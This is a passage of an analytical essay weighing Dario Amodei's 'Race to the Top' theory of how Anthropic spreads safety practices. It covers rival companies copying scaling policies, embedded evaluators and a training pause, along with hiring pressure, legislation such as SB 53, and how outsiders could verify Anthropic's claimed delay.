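Amodei uses the term *Race to the Top* for his theory of how Anthropic improves what other AI companies do. By showing that responsible practices are possible and giving competitors commercial reasons to copy them, Anthropic hopes to make the industry safer than it would have been without the company. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

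Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that competitors copy the racing as well as the good practices. He thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, so raising everyone to them would not make up for a faster race. He also notes that Amodei concedes the strategy still works to some extent from second place.

In the simple model, the theory is a claim about *r*. It could be true of some practices and false of others, so it helps to look at how restraint might spread.

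**Imitation.** Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading companies followed with their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. This is good evidence that competitors copy documents, but weaker evidence that Anthropic caused the change. METR (then called ARC Evals) was promoting such policies to several companies, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish one. Obsolete also reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without first spelling out the next level of risk in detail, although its original policy had promised to do so. Anthropic replied that it had revised the original policy.

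*Embedded evaluators*, outsiders whom a company gives roughly the access of an employee, are a clearer case. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that recommended similar steps. After Anthropic released Mythos to a small group of partners, OpenAI planned to do the same with a cybersecurity product. But two companies facing the same danger, or the same shortage of chips, might reach the same decision separately.

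Competitors have shown much less interest in copying a delay. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published a statement that called for limits on superintelligence and asked other companies to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement set no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. Companies may have copied the evaluator access but not the delay because letting in some evaluators sets them back less than losing six weeks.

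**Hiring.** When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice there, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because few people can do this work and every company wants them. But Amodei gives no example of a practice that spread this way, and he is describing his own success. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about the practice, which would give competitors a false impression of what attracts staff. If someone published the dates of these conversations and of any policy changes that followed, we could begin to test the claim.

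**Shared standards.** Companies could also agree in advance to hold back together. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when one developer finds a dangerous capability in a model, it should pause and notify the others, who would also pause related work until they had adequate precautions. The scheme would make *r* equal to 1 for everyone who took part. It faces a legal difficulty because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to produce less. The pauses of 2026 did not follow this scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own terms, and there was no common threshold for when Google should join them.

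A law can bind companies that would never volunteer, and a voluntary example can make that law easier to pass. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The leading companies already had them by then, so legislators could make a common practice mandatory. This sequence, in which one company's policy spread to others and then became law, is the best evidence for the Race to the Top. But it concerned disclosure, and no company had to slow down. Anthropic hopes its 14-day experiment will lead to a law requiring a waiting period in the same way, but Amodei's essay names no bill or sponsor.

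Anthropic has not always pushed legislation in the same direction. In October 2026, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Critics said it would override parts of SB 53, and an Anthropic policy lead soon promised to revise it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects more broadly that rules of this kind would let the leading companies shut out newcomers who can't afford the lawyers. A law might therefore slow frontier AI development and also protect the companies already at the frontier.

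### What outsiders cannot check

A competitor can match a pause only if it believes the pause is real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the security and alignment work is good enough. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the weeks of the pause on their later training anyway. If so, the pause delayed very little.

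There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic disclosed it to investors on 26 October, a month before the essay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that, in the filing, Anthropic described a delay of more than a month and warned that such pauses could leave it behind its competitors. A false statement in the filing could bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something. A fake pause would also be hard to hide from employees, any of whom might expose it.

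None of this shows what the delay cost. Anthropic's share price is only weak evidence of how investors saw the six-week delay. It rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay, but managers of index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

The 14-day rule is harder still to verify. Somebody has to decide whether an experiment counts as safety research, which is exempt, or as work on making models more capable, and many experiments are both. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei mentions no log of which jobs used the new model and no outside check on the 14 days. Embedded evaluators could fill much of this gap by recording when a training run was planned to start, when it actually started and what the chips did in between. They could then confirm the delay without publishing anything about the model.
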